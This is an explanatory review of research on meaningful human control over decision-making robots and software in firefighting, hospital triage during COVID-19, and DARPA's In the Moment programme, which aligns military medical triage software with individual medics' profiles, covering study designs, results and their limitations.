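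The independent robot kept many decisions that scored between 4.2 and 5.0, the range where the survey suggested people would rather decide for themselves. Participants took back only 26.99% of these on average, but this varied widely between individuals. In interviews with 22 of the participants, those who had left decisions to the robot mostly described it as competent, predictable and ethical.

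Their confidence was reasonable in this simulation, because both robots followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible and the researchers did not program either to make bad decisions. The 4.2 threshold measures discomfort, not error, so leaving a decision at 4.4 with a competent robot isn't necessarily a mistake. But it does mean the right to override did not restore the division of work the survey respondents seemed to want.

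The choice of robot made no significant difference to the share of victims rescued. Participants rescued between 82% and 100% of the victims, and most rescued all of them. The researchers had designed the task to be achievable, which left little room for either robot to do better. A harder task might have shown whether handing more decisions to a person changes how many victims are rescued.

### Explaining features or consequences

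All participants saw the facts, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the sensitivity score from a baseline. For a rescue, the chart might show that a short time to collapse had raised the score while a moderate temperature had lowered it. A third group saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option instead of the chart.

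The group that saw consequences took decisions back from the robots more often than the other two groups. The difference was modest with the cautious robot. With the independent robot, it grew once sensitivity passed 4.1, while the other two groups overrode the robot at about the same rate however sensitive the decision was. The overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the type of explanation is far from the main influence on whether people step in.

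A likely reason for the difference is that the two explanations give different information. The chart shows why the robot classified a decision as it did, which helps an overseer check the classification. The consequences describe what could happen to the victim and the firefighters, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know when deciding whether to take over. One interviewee took a decision back because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". Another, who had received no extra explanation, judged each case separately and had not understood how the robot calculated sensitivity.

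Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, tested another addition to the chart with 40 students in a similar simulation. The software searched for the smallest change in the facts that would have changed who made the decision. In the 70-minute case above, for example, it could show the overseer that the cautious robot would have handed over the rescue decision if less than an hour had been left. Students who saw these comparisons rated the robot's ability at 5.82, against 5.38 for those who saw only the chart. Moral trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Students who saw the comparisons overrode 1.6% of the robot's decisions, against 6% in the other group, but this difference was not significant either.

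Explaining the classification more fully may therefore make a robot look more capable without making people more willing to step in. Showing the consequences seems a better way to keep people alert to grave decisions.

Verhagen and colleagues wrote the consequences in advance, using their knowledge of the tasks, but a real robot would have to predict them in a burning building. The choice of consequences could also steer the overseer, because a message that emphasizes the danger to the crew could encourage a different decision from one that emphasizes the victim. More overrides are an improvement only if people then choose well, and the share of victims rescued did not differ significantly between the three groups.

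### A control score set by the weakest component

To measure meaningful human control, the researchers combined five components, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Operational control:** how well participants felt they had coped, including with time pressure, according to a questionnaire from the hospital triage experiments.
- **Involvement:** how many questions about the fire and the victims they answered correctly when the simulation paused.
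- **Understanding of the robot:** how many questions about its behaviour they answered correctly.
- **Interaction:** how often they correctly took over a decision or left it alone.
- **Responsibility:** how far they held themselves and the robot morally responsible for bad outcomes.

The final score is the lowest of the five. If a participant scores 0.8, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, the result is 0.4, and only a higher third score would raise it. The method comes from research on automated driving. It uses the lowest score because strengths in one area can't make up for a failure in another. For example, an attentive overseer who misunderstands the robot still lacks control over it.

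Understanding of the robot was most often the lowest component of the control score, in 39.46% of cases. This probably helps explain why showing consequences led to more overrides but did not significantly raise the score. For many participants, the score depended on how well they understood the robot, and overriding it more often did not improve their understanding.

The rules for correct interaction also favoured the cautious robot. It kept only decisions that scored 3.5 or less, so the researchers always counted not overriding it as correct. With the independent robot, they counted not overriding it as a mistake whenever the score was 4.2 or more. Interaction was the lowest component in 1.37% of cases with the cautious robot and 18.92% with the independent one. Part of the cautious robot's higher control score may therefore come from the assumption that 4.2 is the right threshold.

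With the cautious robot, operational control was the lowest component in 26.03% of cases, compared with 12.16% for the independent robot, probably because participants had more decisions to make under time pressure. Lowering the threshold further would presumably make this problem worse, leaving an overloaded person to make the decisions that the robot had handed over to keep them under human control.

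Before the experiment, the researchers and five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science discussed how to measure control. The experts specialised in meaningful human control, not firefighting. Verhagen and colleagues report in the 2024 paper that most of the experts found the lowest-component method useful, but all opposed setting a pass mark. They preferred the separate scores, because a single number does not show what needs fixing.

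The 2024 paper illustrates this with two imaginary operators. One is overloaded and scores 0 for interaction, but 4 for understanding the robot and 4 for understanding their responsibility. The other is inexperienced and scores 2 on all three. The overloaded operator gets the lower final score, 0 against 2, but has only one problem to fix. Having the robot send fewer messages might be enough, while the inexperienced operator needs training.

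### Decisions the robot never hands over

Whether a robot hands over a decision depends on its reading of the situation. When a hot building has 25 minutes left and the victim is far from the source of the fire, the score is 5.22, so both robots should hand over the decision. If a faulty sensor reports a temperature below the safety limit, the score drops to 3.31 and neither robot hands it over. Overestimating the remaining time as 60 minutes has the same effect, because it lowers the score to 3.47.

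The overseer can still catch the error but has little reason to look for it, because the screen shows the wrong temperature, a low sensitivity score and a robot already handling the decision. In the experiment, the robots calculated their scores from the true state of the simulated building, and participants still left most of the decisions scored above 4.2 with the independent robot. Overseers would probably do worse if the displayed score were too low.

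In the 2024 paper, a hit is when the overseer takes back a sensitive decision that the robot has wrongly kept, and a miss is when they don't. The hit rate is hits divided by hits plus misses. Two of the experts thought this rate mattered much more for human control than how often the overseer stepped in needlessly. Needless overrides take time, which is scarce in a fire, but they leave a person in charge of the decision.

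The experts also wanted to know why each miss happened. All of them saw a miss by an overloaded operator as a sign that control was lacking, because the system required more than a person could reasonably do. One expert argued that an operator who could not have known the decision was sensitive should not be held responsible, and that the question then is whether responsibility passes to the designer or to nobody.

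The robot could reduce misses by taking account of its own uncertainty. If its temperature reading in the example were uncertain, it could calculate the score for both a hot and a cool building, and hand over the decision if either score exceeded the threshold. It would then hand over more decisions, some of them needlessly, and a sensor that failed without warning would still cause misses.

Better sensors would not help with decisions that have no formula. The simulated robots always went to the nearest unexplored office, which partly determined who was found first, but they never scored that choice or handed it to a person. A real fire involves many more such actions. In *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, a study that asked potential users about robots for fire and rescue, participants gave the example of a robot opening a window. The extra oxygen could change how the fire behaves, even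 though the action looks trivial. A robot with formulas for only four decisions would open the window without scoring the decision.

### Whose comfort sets the threshold

Firefighters chose the facts in the formulas, but the 4.2 threshold was based on how comfortable the survey respondents felt. Comfort is a doubtful guide to who should decide, because people may be uneasy about a robot making a decision that it makes well, or relaxed about one whose dangers they don't understand. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for when a robot should hand over a decision, but defend 4.2 as at least grounded in human judgements.

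That is a fair defence of using a survey, but not necessarily this one, because the people who would work with the robot might choose a different threshold. In *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, participants in the fire and rescue sessions mostly preferred semi-autonomous robots. They would trust a robot to gather information or carry out simple actions, but did not want it to intervene in firefighters' decisions. If a brigade's own officers agreed, they might set a threshold well below 4.2. A brigade could find out by repeating the survey with its own staff, and the method makes this easy because the threshold is a single number that anyone can inspect and change.

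The participants also differed from the robot's likely overseers. The researchers recruited them from their university and among personal contacts. Sixty-eight of the 72 were under 35, and 67 had at least a bachelor's degree. An experienced fire officer might recognise a dangerous decision faster and override the robot more often, or might find the robot's behaviour familiar and not intervene.

### From the simulation to a working robot

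One person still drove the Rotterdam brigade's robot by remote control in 2026, according to *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026), the dissertation that includes the experiment. Verhagen argues that people should make the moral decisions while robots help them understand what is at stake, and rejects the idea of a firefighting robot that decides by itself where to go, what to do and whom to rescue. The dissertation concludes that responsible teamwork requires robots to explain potential consequences. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that such explanations make people somewhat more likely to step in.

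Firefighters told Verhagen that they most needed robots that could navigate more independently, because steering by camera through smoke is difficult. Yet they preferred active, explicit control to full autonomy. Verhagen's team responded with TEAMS, a system that suggests three nearby destinations, explains its ranking and drives to the one the operator picks. The operator also marks doors, victims and obstacles on the map. TEAMS has no sensitivity score or threshold, and the operator chooses every destination.

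The researchers tested TEAMS on a small wheeled robot among cardboard boxes, with waste bins as victims and a blurred camera image to imitate smoke. Four people tried both TEAMS and ordinary remote control. With TEAMS, the median number of crashes fell from 3 to 0.5, but the median share of rooms explored also fell, from 87.5% to 37.5%, and the share of victims found fell from 75% to 33%. The participants still valued its suggestions and said the system became easier to use with practice. Four people are too few for firm conclusions, but having to approve every destination may make a search much slower.

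Another 26 people only watched videos of the two systems. They judged TEAMS to be more work and less usable than remote control, and most of them preferred remote control. An expert who had driven firefighting robots watched the same videos and disagreed, presumably because he knew how hard it is to steer through smoke. He liked having operators identify victims themselves, but wanted the option of full manual control when none of the three destinations was suitable.

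The expert also pointed out that the best destination depends on the task. TEAMS uses 22 rules to rank destinations, and one of them strongly favours a nearby place that is close to both a door and a victim. Sometimes, he said, a crew might map the whole building before helping the victims. That is a moral decision about who waits, and the ranking rules in TEAMS have already influenced it before the operator chooses from three options.

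## Hospital triage shared between a person and software in three ways

When there are too few hospital beds, someone has to decide which patients go without. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested three ways of dividing that decision between a person and a computer program. They ran the experiment in February 2021, during the second wave of COVID-19, and reported it in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025).

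The experiment involved no robot, only a program that read patient records and assigned beds on a screen, so it can't show how faulty sensors or a machine at the bedside would affect the outcome. But a robot's designers face the same choice of whether it should advise, take over some of the decisions, or act alone on instructions it received beforehand. In an earlier paper, the same team (van der Waa and colleagues) gives underground search and rescue as a case for letting the machine act alone, because the link to its overseer may be too unreliable for anyone to step in.

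### The simulated hospital

The 21 participants had no medical background. Each played the physician on duty during "code black", the Dutch term for a crisis in which hospitals can no longer give every patient normal care. In each round, 16 infected patients arrived at irregular intervals. The participant sent each one to intensive care (three beds), to a ward (six beds), or home. Participants could see the patients in any order, but patients grew sicker and could die while they waited.

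Participants worked from a simplified version of the guidelines that the Netherlands had prepared for its hospitals. These took some non-medical facts into account. For example, a health-care worker infected on duty had priority over an otherwise similar patient. Where the guidelines gave no clear answer, participants could do what they thought best. Dutch hospitals never had to declare code black, but there was heated public debate about the rules at the time, which probably made the simulated choices feel less remote.

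Every participant did the first round alone and then one round with each of the three designs, in random order.

### Advice, divided work and advance instructions

In the advice design, the software shows statistics about earlier patients and recommends a place for the current one. The participant then decides, so a human is in the loop for every patient. The researchers warned participants that the data came from early in the pandemic and that the advice might contain errors.

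In the divided design, the participant gives some patients to the software and keeps the rest. The software triages its patients, with two exceptions. If the right kind of bed is full, it alerts the participant, who can take the patient back. If several of its patients have similar scores, it hands them all over to the participant. The firefighting robot also handed over decisions based on a score, but it scored how sensitive the decision was, while this software scores the patient's claim to a bed.

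In the pre-instructed design, participants state their values beforehand and the software triages all 16 patients. Van den Bosch and colleagues call this "supervised autonomy", but participants cannot change a decision during the round, so they are out of the loop until it ends.

### From one person's values to a patient's bed

After the first round, the researchers asked each participant whether a patient's age, gender, marital status or profession should count when intensive care beds are scarce. Participants who answered yes then said who should have priority, such as people over 60 or people under 60. A program immediately turned the answers into a personal version of the software for the divided and pre-instructed designs.

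The software starts with the severity of the patient's symptoms, from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe). It then rates fitness and the four social factors from −1 to +1 and adds the average of those five ratings. A patient who scores 3 or more goes to intensive care, one who scores at least 2 but less than 3 goes to the ward, and one who scores below 2 goes home. If the participant has no view on age or profession, the software uses the values in the guidelines, which favour younger patients and health-care workers infected on duty.

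Van den Bosch and colleagues work through an example with a participant who favours older people, women, married people and care workers. The example has two patients, both with moderate symptoms and low fitness.

| | Married female nurse, 62 | Single male librarian, 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | 2 |
| Fitness | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Age | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Profession | +1 | −1 |
| Gender | +1 | −1 |
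| Marital status | +1 | −1 |
| Average of the last five | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| Final score | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Place | Ward | Home |

In the advice design, the participant opens the nurse's record, looks at the statistics and the recommendation, and chooses a bed for her. Her score of 2.6 is not used, because that software does not use the participant's values. In the divided design, if the participant has left her to the software, it gives her a ward bed if one is free. If the ward is full, it alerts the participant before sending her home, and if another of its patients scores 2.3, it hands both patients over to the participant. In the pre-instructed design, she gets a ward bed if one is left and otherwise goes home, and nobody can intervene.

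The divided design therefore brings in a person for shortages and close scores, but neither rule would send the librarian's case to a person. He has the same symptoms and fitness as the nurse, and only the participant's social preferences put him 1.4 points behind her. Because those preferences were so strong, the software treats the case as clear and sends him home without human review, even though this is the decision in the example that a person would most need to defend.

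The questionnaire also recorded only the direction of each preference, and the researchers chose how much each one counted. In the version of the software that van der Waa and colleagues had used three months earlier, each answer moved the score by 0.25 and intensive care started at 2.5. With the same condition and the same participant preferences, the nurse would have scored at least 2.5 in that version and gone to intensive care instead of the ward.

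Personal values can also conflict with the guidelines. If the librarian had been severely ill but fairly fit, the guidelines would have called for intensive care, but the software would have scored him at 2.4 and sent him to the ward, even if all three intensive care beds were empty. Van der Waa and colleagues cite favouring patients by marital status, where guidelines prohibit it, as an example of a bias people should be able to catch. Yet a participant who answers yes to the question about marital status deliberately puts that preference into the software.

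Hospitals may prefer one standard version of the software to a personal version for each doctor. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, studied software for decisions about continuing or withdrawing life support in intensive care. They suggest that the software might help standardise these decisions, which vary significantly across European units. A patient who would get a bed under one doctor's version but not under another's could reasonably object to tailoring the software at all.

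### Measuring control in three parts

Van den Bosch and colleagues divide meaningful human control into three components and measure each separately.

Subjective control is the participant's own sense of being in control. After each round, participants rated statements about time pressure, their overview of patients and beds, and whether care had been well distributed. They also reviewed four randomly chosen patients and rated how content they were with the decisions.

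Normative control is the ability to make the team follow rules set by an outside authority, in this case the triage guidelines. The researchers measured it as the share of decisions that complied with the guidelines. An ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience had reviewed all 64 patient records beforehand and judged which placements would comply.

Moral control is the ability to make the team act on the participant's own values. A decision scored +1 if it matched the participant's values from the questionnaire, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated to them. For a participant who favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, sending them to the ward scored 0 and sending them home scored −1.

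A team can do well on normative control even if no one is controlling it. For example, a participant who accepts every recommendation will have an excellent record if the recommendations follow the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a system may comply by coincidence and call compliance a weak measure, although they think sustained compliance is generally good evidence of control.

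### Results for the three designs

The designs differed most clearly in compliance and survival. Participants' decisions complied with the guidelines 54% of the time. Compliance was highest in the divided design, followed by the advice design. The pre-instructed software did not do significantly better than participants working alone. The advice and divided designs also had the most patients alive after one simulated day.

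For each comparison, the table gives the t-statistic, which is the size of the difference relative to its uncertainty. With 21 participants, a value above about 2.09 is significant.

| Comparison | Compliance with guidelines | Surviving patients |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and working alone | 3.15 | 7.1 |
| Divided work and working alone | 5.58 | 2.26 |
| Pre-instructed software and working alone | 1.57 | 2.03 |
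| Advice and pre-instructed software | 2.76 | 8.60 |
| Divided work and pre-instructed software | 8.37 | 4.94 |
| Advice and divided work | 3.31 | 2.81 |

These values suggest that more patients survived with advice than with divided work, although divided work produced better compliance with the guidelines. This can happen because following the guidelines for each patient does not always save the most patients. Some participants appeared to plan ahead by putting a severely ill but fit patient on the ward to keep an intensive care bed for someone sicker. The ambulance nurse judged each record without knowing how many beds were free, so this counted as a violation even when it was sensible. The software did not plan ahead, but compared each score with fixed limits and filled the beds as patients came.

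The experiment can't show that the designs alone caused these differences. Each design had its own set of 16 patients. The researchers made the four sets similar, but an easier set would still have made its design look better. Participants always worked alone first, so some of their later improvement may have come from practice. The survival figures depend on a health model that the researchers built to be plausible but do not claim is medically valid.

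Participants' sense of control did not differ significantly between the designs. Their contentment with the decisions averaged 3.1 and was lowest for the pre-instructed software, though not significantly so. Van den Bosch and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their subjective measures can detect differences in control, because participants rated the pre-instructed design less likeable and less believable than the other two. Those ratings show how the work felt, but a person can dislike a task and still feel in control of it.

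The measure of moral control failed. On its scale from −1 to +1, the averages were −0.02 for working alone, 0.12 for advice, −0.22 for divided work and −0.14 for the pre-instructed software, and overall they did not differ significantly from zero. The researchers mostly blame the questionnaire, because people gave their opinions in the abstract and had little reason to reflect on them.

The pre-instructed software made every decision with a formula that contained the participant's values, yet its score for following them was slightly negative. Shallow answers can't explain this, because the researchers compared the decisions with the same answers that went into the formula. The formula gives severity much more weight than social factors, so the software will usually send home a favoured patient with mild symptoms, and that decision scores −1. Since the measure fails to detect values in decisions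 partly calculated from them, it is unlikely to detect them in decisions made by people.

### Why less burden came with less control

Moral load is the effort of considering and applying moral principles. After each round, participants rated how responsible they had felt for the patients, how often the guidelines had been inconclusive, and whether they had made choices they were uncomfortable with or would be reluctant to make in real life. Moral load was significantly lower with the pre-instructed software than in any other round, including the one without software.

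Part of this difference follows from the questions, since someone who made no choices during the round has little reason to report making uncomfortable ones. But participants also told the experimenter that they felt less involved. This fits a simpler explanation, that having to choose between patients burdens a person but also gives them influence over the outcome, so software that removes the choice removes both.

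Advice did not lower the moral load, since participants still had to decide about every patient. Divided work did not lower it either, which is more surprising because participants had fewer patients to triage. The likely reason is that the software mainly took over the easy cases, which took little effort anyway, and returned patients who had close scores or for whom it had no suitable bed. A robot that hands over only hard decisions may save its overseer time without making the job less distressing.

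A low moral load is not necessarily a good sign. Some of the discomfort comes from noticing that a patient will lose out, and an overseer who feels none may no longer be paying attention. But a physician could also be so distressed that patients die in the waiting room. The experiment does not show how much load is too much. Moral load was lower with the pre-instructed software, but the software did not save more patients.

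The results are weaker evidence against instructing machines in advance. Participants answered at most eight short questions, could not set the weights and could not correct the software after seeing it work. Van der Waa and colleagues intended people to improve the software gradually by repeating the questionnaire after each period of use, but the study included only one round. A medical team that spent weeks writing instructions and trying them on old cases would have much more control than these participants.

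### Health professionals in the same simulation

All the participants were highly educated and aged between 19 and 47, and none had ever had to turn away a patient. Lay people may find triage difficult even without supervising software, and van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that trained staff might exert better control.

An earlier study by van der Waa and colleagues gives some idea of how professionals might react. In November 2020, seven people with health-care experience tried a similar simulation. Three worked in hospitals, and four had done triage as volunteers for organisations such as the Red Cross. The participants thought aloud as they worked and were interviewed afterwards. They rated the realism of the task at about 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

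Five of the seven participants ranked the advice design first. Six liked the pre-instructed design least because they couldn't influence its decisions directly, and the seventh would accept it only if they could overrule the software. Some recognised their own values in what the software did, but none felt that answering the questionnaire had given them control. One did not feel like a member of the team because they had no say in where patients went.

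Dividing the patients between a professional and the software made triage faster, and one professional deliberately left patients to the software so that those patients would get care sooner. But five professionals found it hard to keep an overview. They shared the beds with the software, which might fill the last intensive care bed while they were considering someone else for it, so they felt they had to watch its patients as well as their own. Two robots and a medic sharing one ambulance would have the same problem.

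On average, the professionals rated their agreement that they felt responsible for the patients' well-being at 4.58 out of 5 when the software advised them and 4.16 when they divided the work with it. In interviews, they said they did not feel responsible for the software's decisions, although the researchers had told them they were. The difference in ratings means little by itself because there were only seven participants, who all tried the designs in the same order. The interviews matter more because the professionals gave the same account in their own words.

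*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which people felt more responsible for a moral failure by their team when their partner was an AI than when it was a person. Those with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 47.81 on average, and those with a human partner at 40.81. This experiment varied the kind of partner, while the triage studies varied how much the person had to do. Someone may therefore feel more responsible working with a machine than with a colleague, but still feel less responsible when the machine does all the work.

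The professionals rarely read the software's explanations during the task, though they considered them useful afterwards. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said. When the software's advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a reason to change their minds. They assumed the advice represented what doctors generally decide, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best".

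The advice had in fact come from ten people with no medical expertise. They had said where they would send each patient if beds were unlimited, and the software recommended their most common answer that was still available. So experienced professionals were deferring to lay people who had never had to ration beds. The software's explanations might have corrected the misunderstanding, but no one had time to read them.

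### When the advice is biased

Sound advice improved the participants' decisions, but a design that depends on good advice also needs people who can reject bad advice. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this in a similar pandemic simulation. Some participants received sound advice from software, and others received biased advice. Every participant was in the loop and made the final decision, yet the data suggest that those who received biased advice did not correct the bias.

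Van der Stigchel and colleagues call the study exploratory and conclude only that people "may not be sufficiently in control". The master's thesis *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents* (2021), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the software gave no explanations. Explanations might have helped, but the professionals in the earlier study seldom read the ones they had. Automation bias is a plausible cause. Another is that a participant who triages 16 patients one at a time may find each recommendation reasonable and never notice that the recommendations together disadvantage one group.

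Medical training doesn't seem to be enough protection. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, participants read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or, if they thought the man might become violent, call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

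Without advice, the participants' decisions were unbiased. According to *Just Following AI Orders*, a report on the same research, recommendations from a biased algorithm led both clinicians and non-experts to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, participants' decisions remained unbiased.

That suggests a change to the triage software, which currently shows statistics about earlier patients and a recommendation together. The health professionals valued the statistics most, and five of them missed having the statistics when they moved to the divided design. The software could show the statistics first and reveal its recommendation only after the physician had made a provisional choice. The physician could then compare the recommendation with their own opinion. This would take a little longer for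 each patient, and the statistics could also be biased if the earlier patients had been treated unfairly.

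## Triage software that imitates a chosen medic

In the Moment, a DARPA research programme, also lets software triage casualties without a person's approval. Its researchers infer a medic's priorities from the medic's choices in test cases, then set the software to choose the same way. In the Dutch experiment, people instructed the software beforehand by stating their values in a short questionnaire. DARPA's software imitates one person rather than combining many people's opinions, as public surveys do.

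DARPA wants such software for emergencies that leave no time to consult anyone. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) give the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, after which a small team at Sunrise Hospital received more than 200 patients with gunshot wounds. They argue that some decisions have to be made within seconds, so waiting for human oversight would take too long.

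Experts also disagree about such decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) compares triage with medical imaging, where radiologists may draw the edge of the same organ in different places. Imaging software performs as well as a human if its edge falls within the spread of the experts' edges. The programme applies the same idea to triage, where it has no set of correct answers but can measure how closely the software's choices resemble a person's.

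The programme has so far worked on software, not robots. Peck (2026) reports in *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* that DARPA also envisions "medicbots" that drag the wounded to safety, inject drugs and form splints around broken limbs. Such a robot would need a way to choose whom to reach first.

### Four attributes

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe a medic's priorities with four attributes.

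| Attribute | What it measures | Example of a choice that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treat the attacker or the victim first |
| Affiliation focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their connection to the medic's own unit | Treat a comrade or a stranger first |
| Personal safety | How far the medic puts their own safety first when in danger | Take cover or go to a casualty under fire |
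| Search or stay | How far the medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones | Leave a patient to check the next room |

None of these attributes measures medical skill, and the list has changed over time. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, used six attributes, including fairness, willingness to take risks and "moral desert", an earlier attribute similar to merit focus. Other teams in the programme studied how much a medic cares about the number of lives saved or the survivors' quality of life.

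### Measuring a medic

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team measured those last two attributes. A medic reads a series of short dilemmas, called probes, each designed to bring out one attribute. One probe shows two casualties and offers five courses of action. Each answer receives a score for the attribute, and the scores together form the medic's profile.

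Cohn and colleagues first tried reducing each profile to a single number, but this squeezed most alignment scores into a narrow range, even for software they had designed to match perfectly. They switched to a probability distribution, a curve that shows how often the medic's answers fall at each level of the attribute. They then compared the medic's curve, P, with the software's curve, Q, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

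JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, so subtracting it from 1 gives a score that rises with similarity. Suppose, to simplify, that each probe has only two answers and that a medic chooses to save the larger number of people in 80% of probes. Software that does so in 60% of probes would score 0.97, and software that does so in 10% would score 0.60.

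Comparing distributions ignores which answer was given to which probe. If the medic and the software each save the larger number in half the probes, the score is a perfect 1, even if they choose differently every time. Cohn and colleagues later added a calibration step that keeps more information about individual probes by comparing each person's answers to a given probe with those of a larger group. For the four newer attributes, McVay and colleagues define the score only in general terms, as the relationship between the person's decisions in the assessment and the software's decisions.

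A profile also needs many answers. Preliminary analyses suggested 30 to 50 probes per person for each scenario, but one of the studies used about 12 per attribute and the next used six. Statistical smoothing can fit a curve to six answers, but it can't show how the medic would have answered questions they were never asked.

### One choice for two medics

The software company Kitware builds programs that follow these profiles. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes its method and reports tests on everyday moral questions and chatbot answers. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes the same approach in military triage. A large language model reads the case and rates every option on each attribute from 0 to 1. The software then uses a formula, rather than the model, to pick the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's profile. With two attributes,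 the distance is the square root of the sum of the two squared differences.

Suppose a speeding army driver hits a pedestrian and then crashes. The driver belongs to the medic's unit and is bleeding heavily. The pedestrian, a soldier from another unit, did nothing wrong and has a broken leg. Two medics, Reyes and Cole, have each supplied a profile. Reyes's profile has a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.2, and Cole's has 0.3 and 0.6. These numbers are invented.

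| Option | Merit rating | Affiliation rating | Distance from Reyes | Distance from Cole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the driver first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Treat the pedestrian first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.78 |

With Reyes's profile, the software treats the pedestrian and leaves the driver bleeding. It treats the driver first with Cole's profile, which is the right medical decision, but the formula reaches it because the driver is a comrade. If the pedestrian were bleeding instead and the ratings stayed the same, Cole's version would still choose the driver. The language model might adjust its ratings for the injuries, but the formula doesn't require it to. The designers could fix this by adding urgency to the profile or by checking urgency first.

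The software could favour guilty casualties on behalf of a medic who doesn't care who is guilty. Such a medic would presumably have a merit focus near 0, and the option closest to that score would be the one with the lowest merit rating.

Kitware's software also explains its choices, which should help people check them. In one of Hu and colleagues' cases, an ambulance crew has loaded a wounded robber when it learns that the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. The researchers had set the model to value continuing care for current patients, and it chose to keep the robber in the ambulance. Its explanation added that judging a patient's worthiness would be inappropriate. That reason belongs to fairness, a value the researchers had not set. When Hu and colleagues sampled several answers to the same case, they picked an explanation at random from those that supported the winning choice.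 The explanation a medic reads therefore supports the decision but may not give the reason that produced it.

### Trust among military medical staff

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64. Each participant first answered probes, then saw decisions by software closely matched to their profile, by software matched as poorly as possible, and by a baseline version with no profile. Participants rated how much they trusted each one.

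Alignment only modestly predicted trust. The correlation was 0.22 when the software matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several, so alignment explained roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned software and the baseline, they chose the aligned version 85% of the time.

These results are compatible because participants had to choose one of the programs, and someone who trusts one slightly more than the other can pick it every time without trusting either very much. Participants also could not keep the decision for themselves. DARPA's original plan included a human triage professional as a third choice, which would have been a harder test, but the 85% figure comes from a comparison of only the two programs.

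Earlier studies gave mixed results. In a study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust. After they simplified the scenarios and added injury severity scores, alignment predicted trust for the attribute about saving lives but not reliably for quality of life. Alignment predicted trust for both attributes once the researchers recalculated the scores with their calibration method, but they had developed that method after seeing the disappointing results, so it needed a fresh test.

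Smith and colleagues ran a simpler study with 263 civilians without triage training. The software made either the same kind of choice as the participant or the opposite kind. Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by 87%, while showing or hiding the software's explanations made no statistically significant difference. So the link between agreement and trust appears in more than one group, although it is weak in each.

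### Virtual reality, British trials and cybersecurity

Answers to written dilemmas may not predict what a medic does in a noisy, confusing emergency. McVay and colleagues therefore put participants in virtual reality, where they could move around and treat casualties more freely. They report that the written assessment predicted the order of treatment, evacuation decisions, the triage tags participants assigned, and behaviour related to proximity and threats. They don't report how large these effects were, and a profile could predict behaviour better than chance but still be wrong about many individual casualties.

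British military medics tried the same tools in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. The trials covered merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and the number of lives saved, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a 2026 report by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Participants made decisions at a desk and then in virtual reality. They then reviewed the choices of a lead "medic" who was either similar to them or different, and decided whether to delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was AI. Dstl has published no results from the trials.

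Hiding the AI, as Cohn and colleagues also did, keeps participants' opinions about machines from affecting their answers. But a medic who would delegate to a like-minded colleague hasn't agreed to delegate to a program. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions and another in which people preferred to delegate to AI, so telling participants about the AI could change their answers in either direction.

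DARPA had planned to spend the second phase on mass-casualty triage. According to Kitware, the phase that began in April 2025 instead extends the work to cybersecurity, where the software must balance keeping data secret against keeping it accurate and available. It must also handle several conflicting attributes at once and estimate which are relevant to a given decision.

Kitware describes the goal as raising the preference for aligned over baseline software from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes it as raising the share of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%. These goals are very different, because a medic might prefer the aligned program in every comparison and still refuse to let it make decisions about any real casualty.

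### Why delegation does not show good judgement

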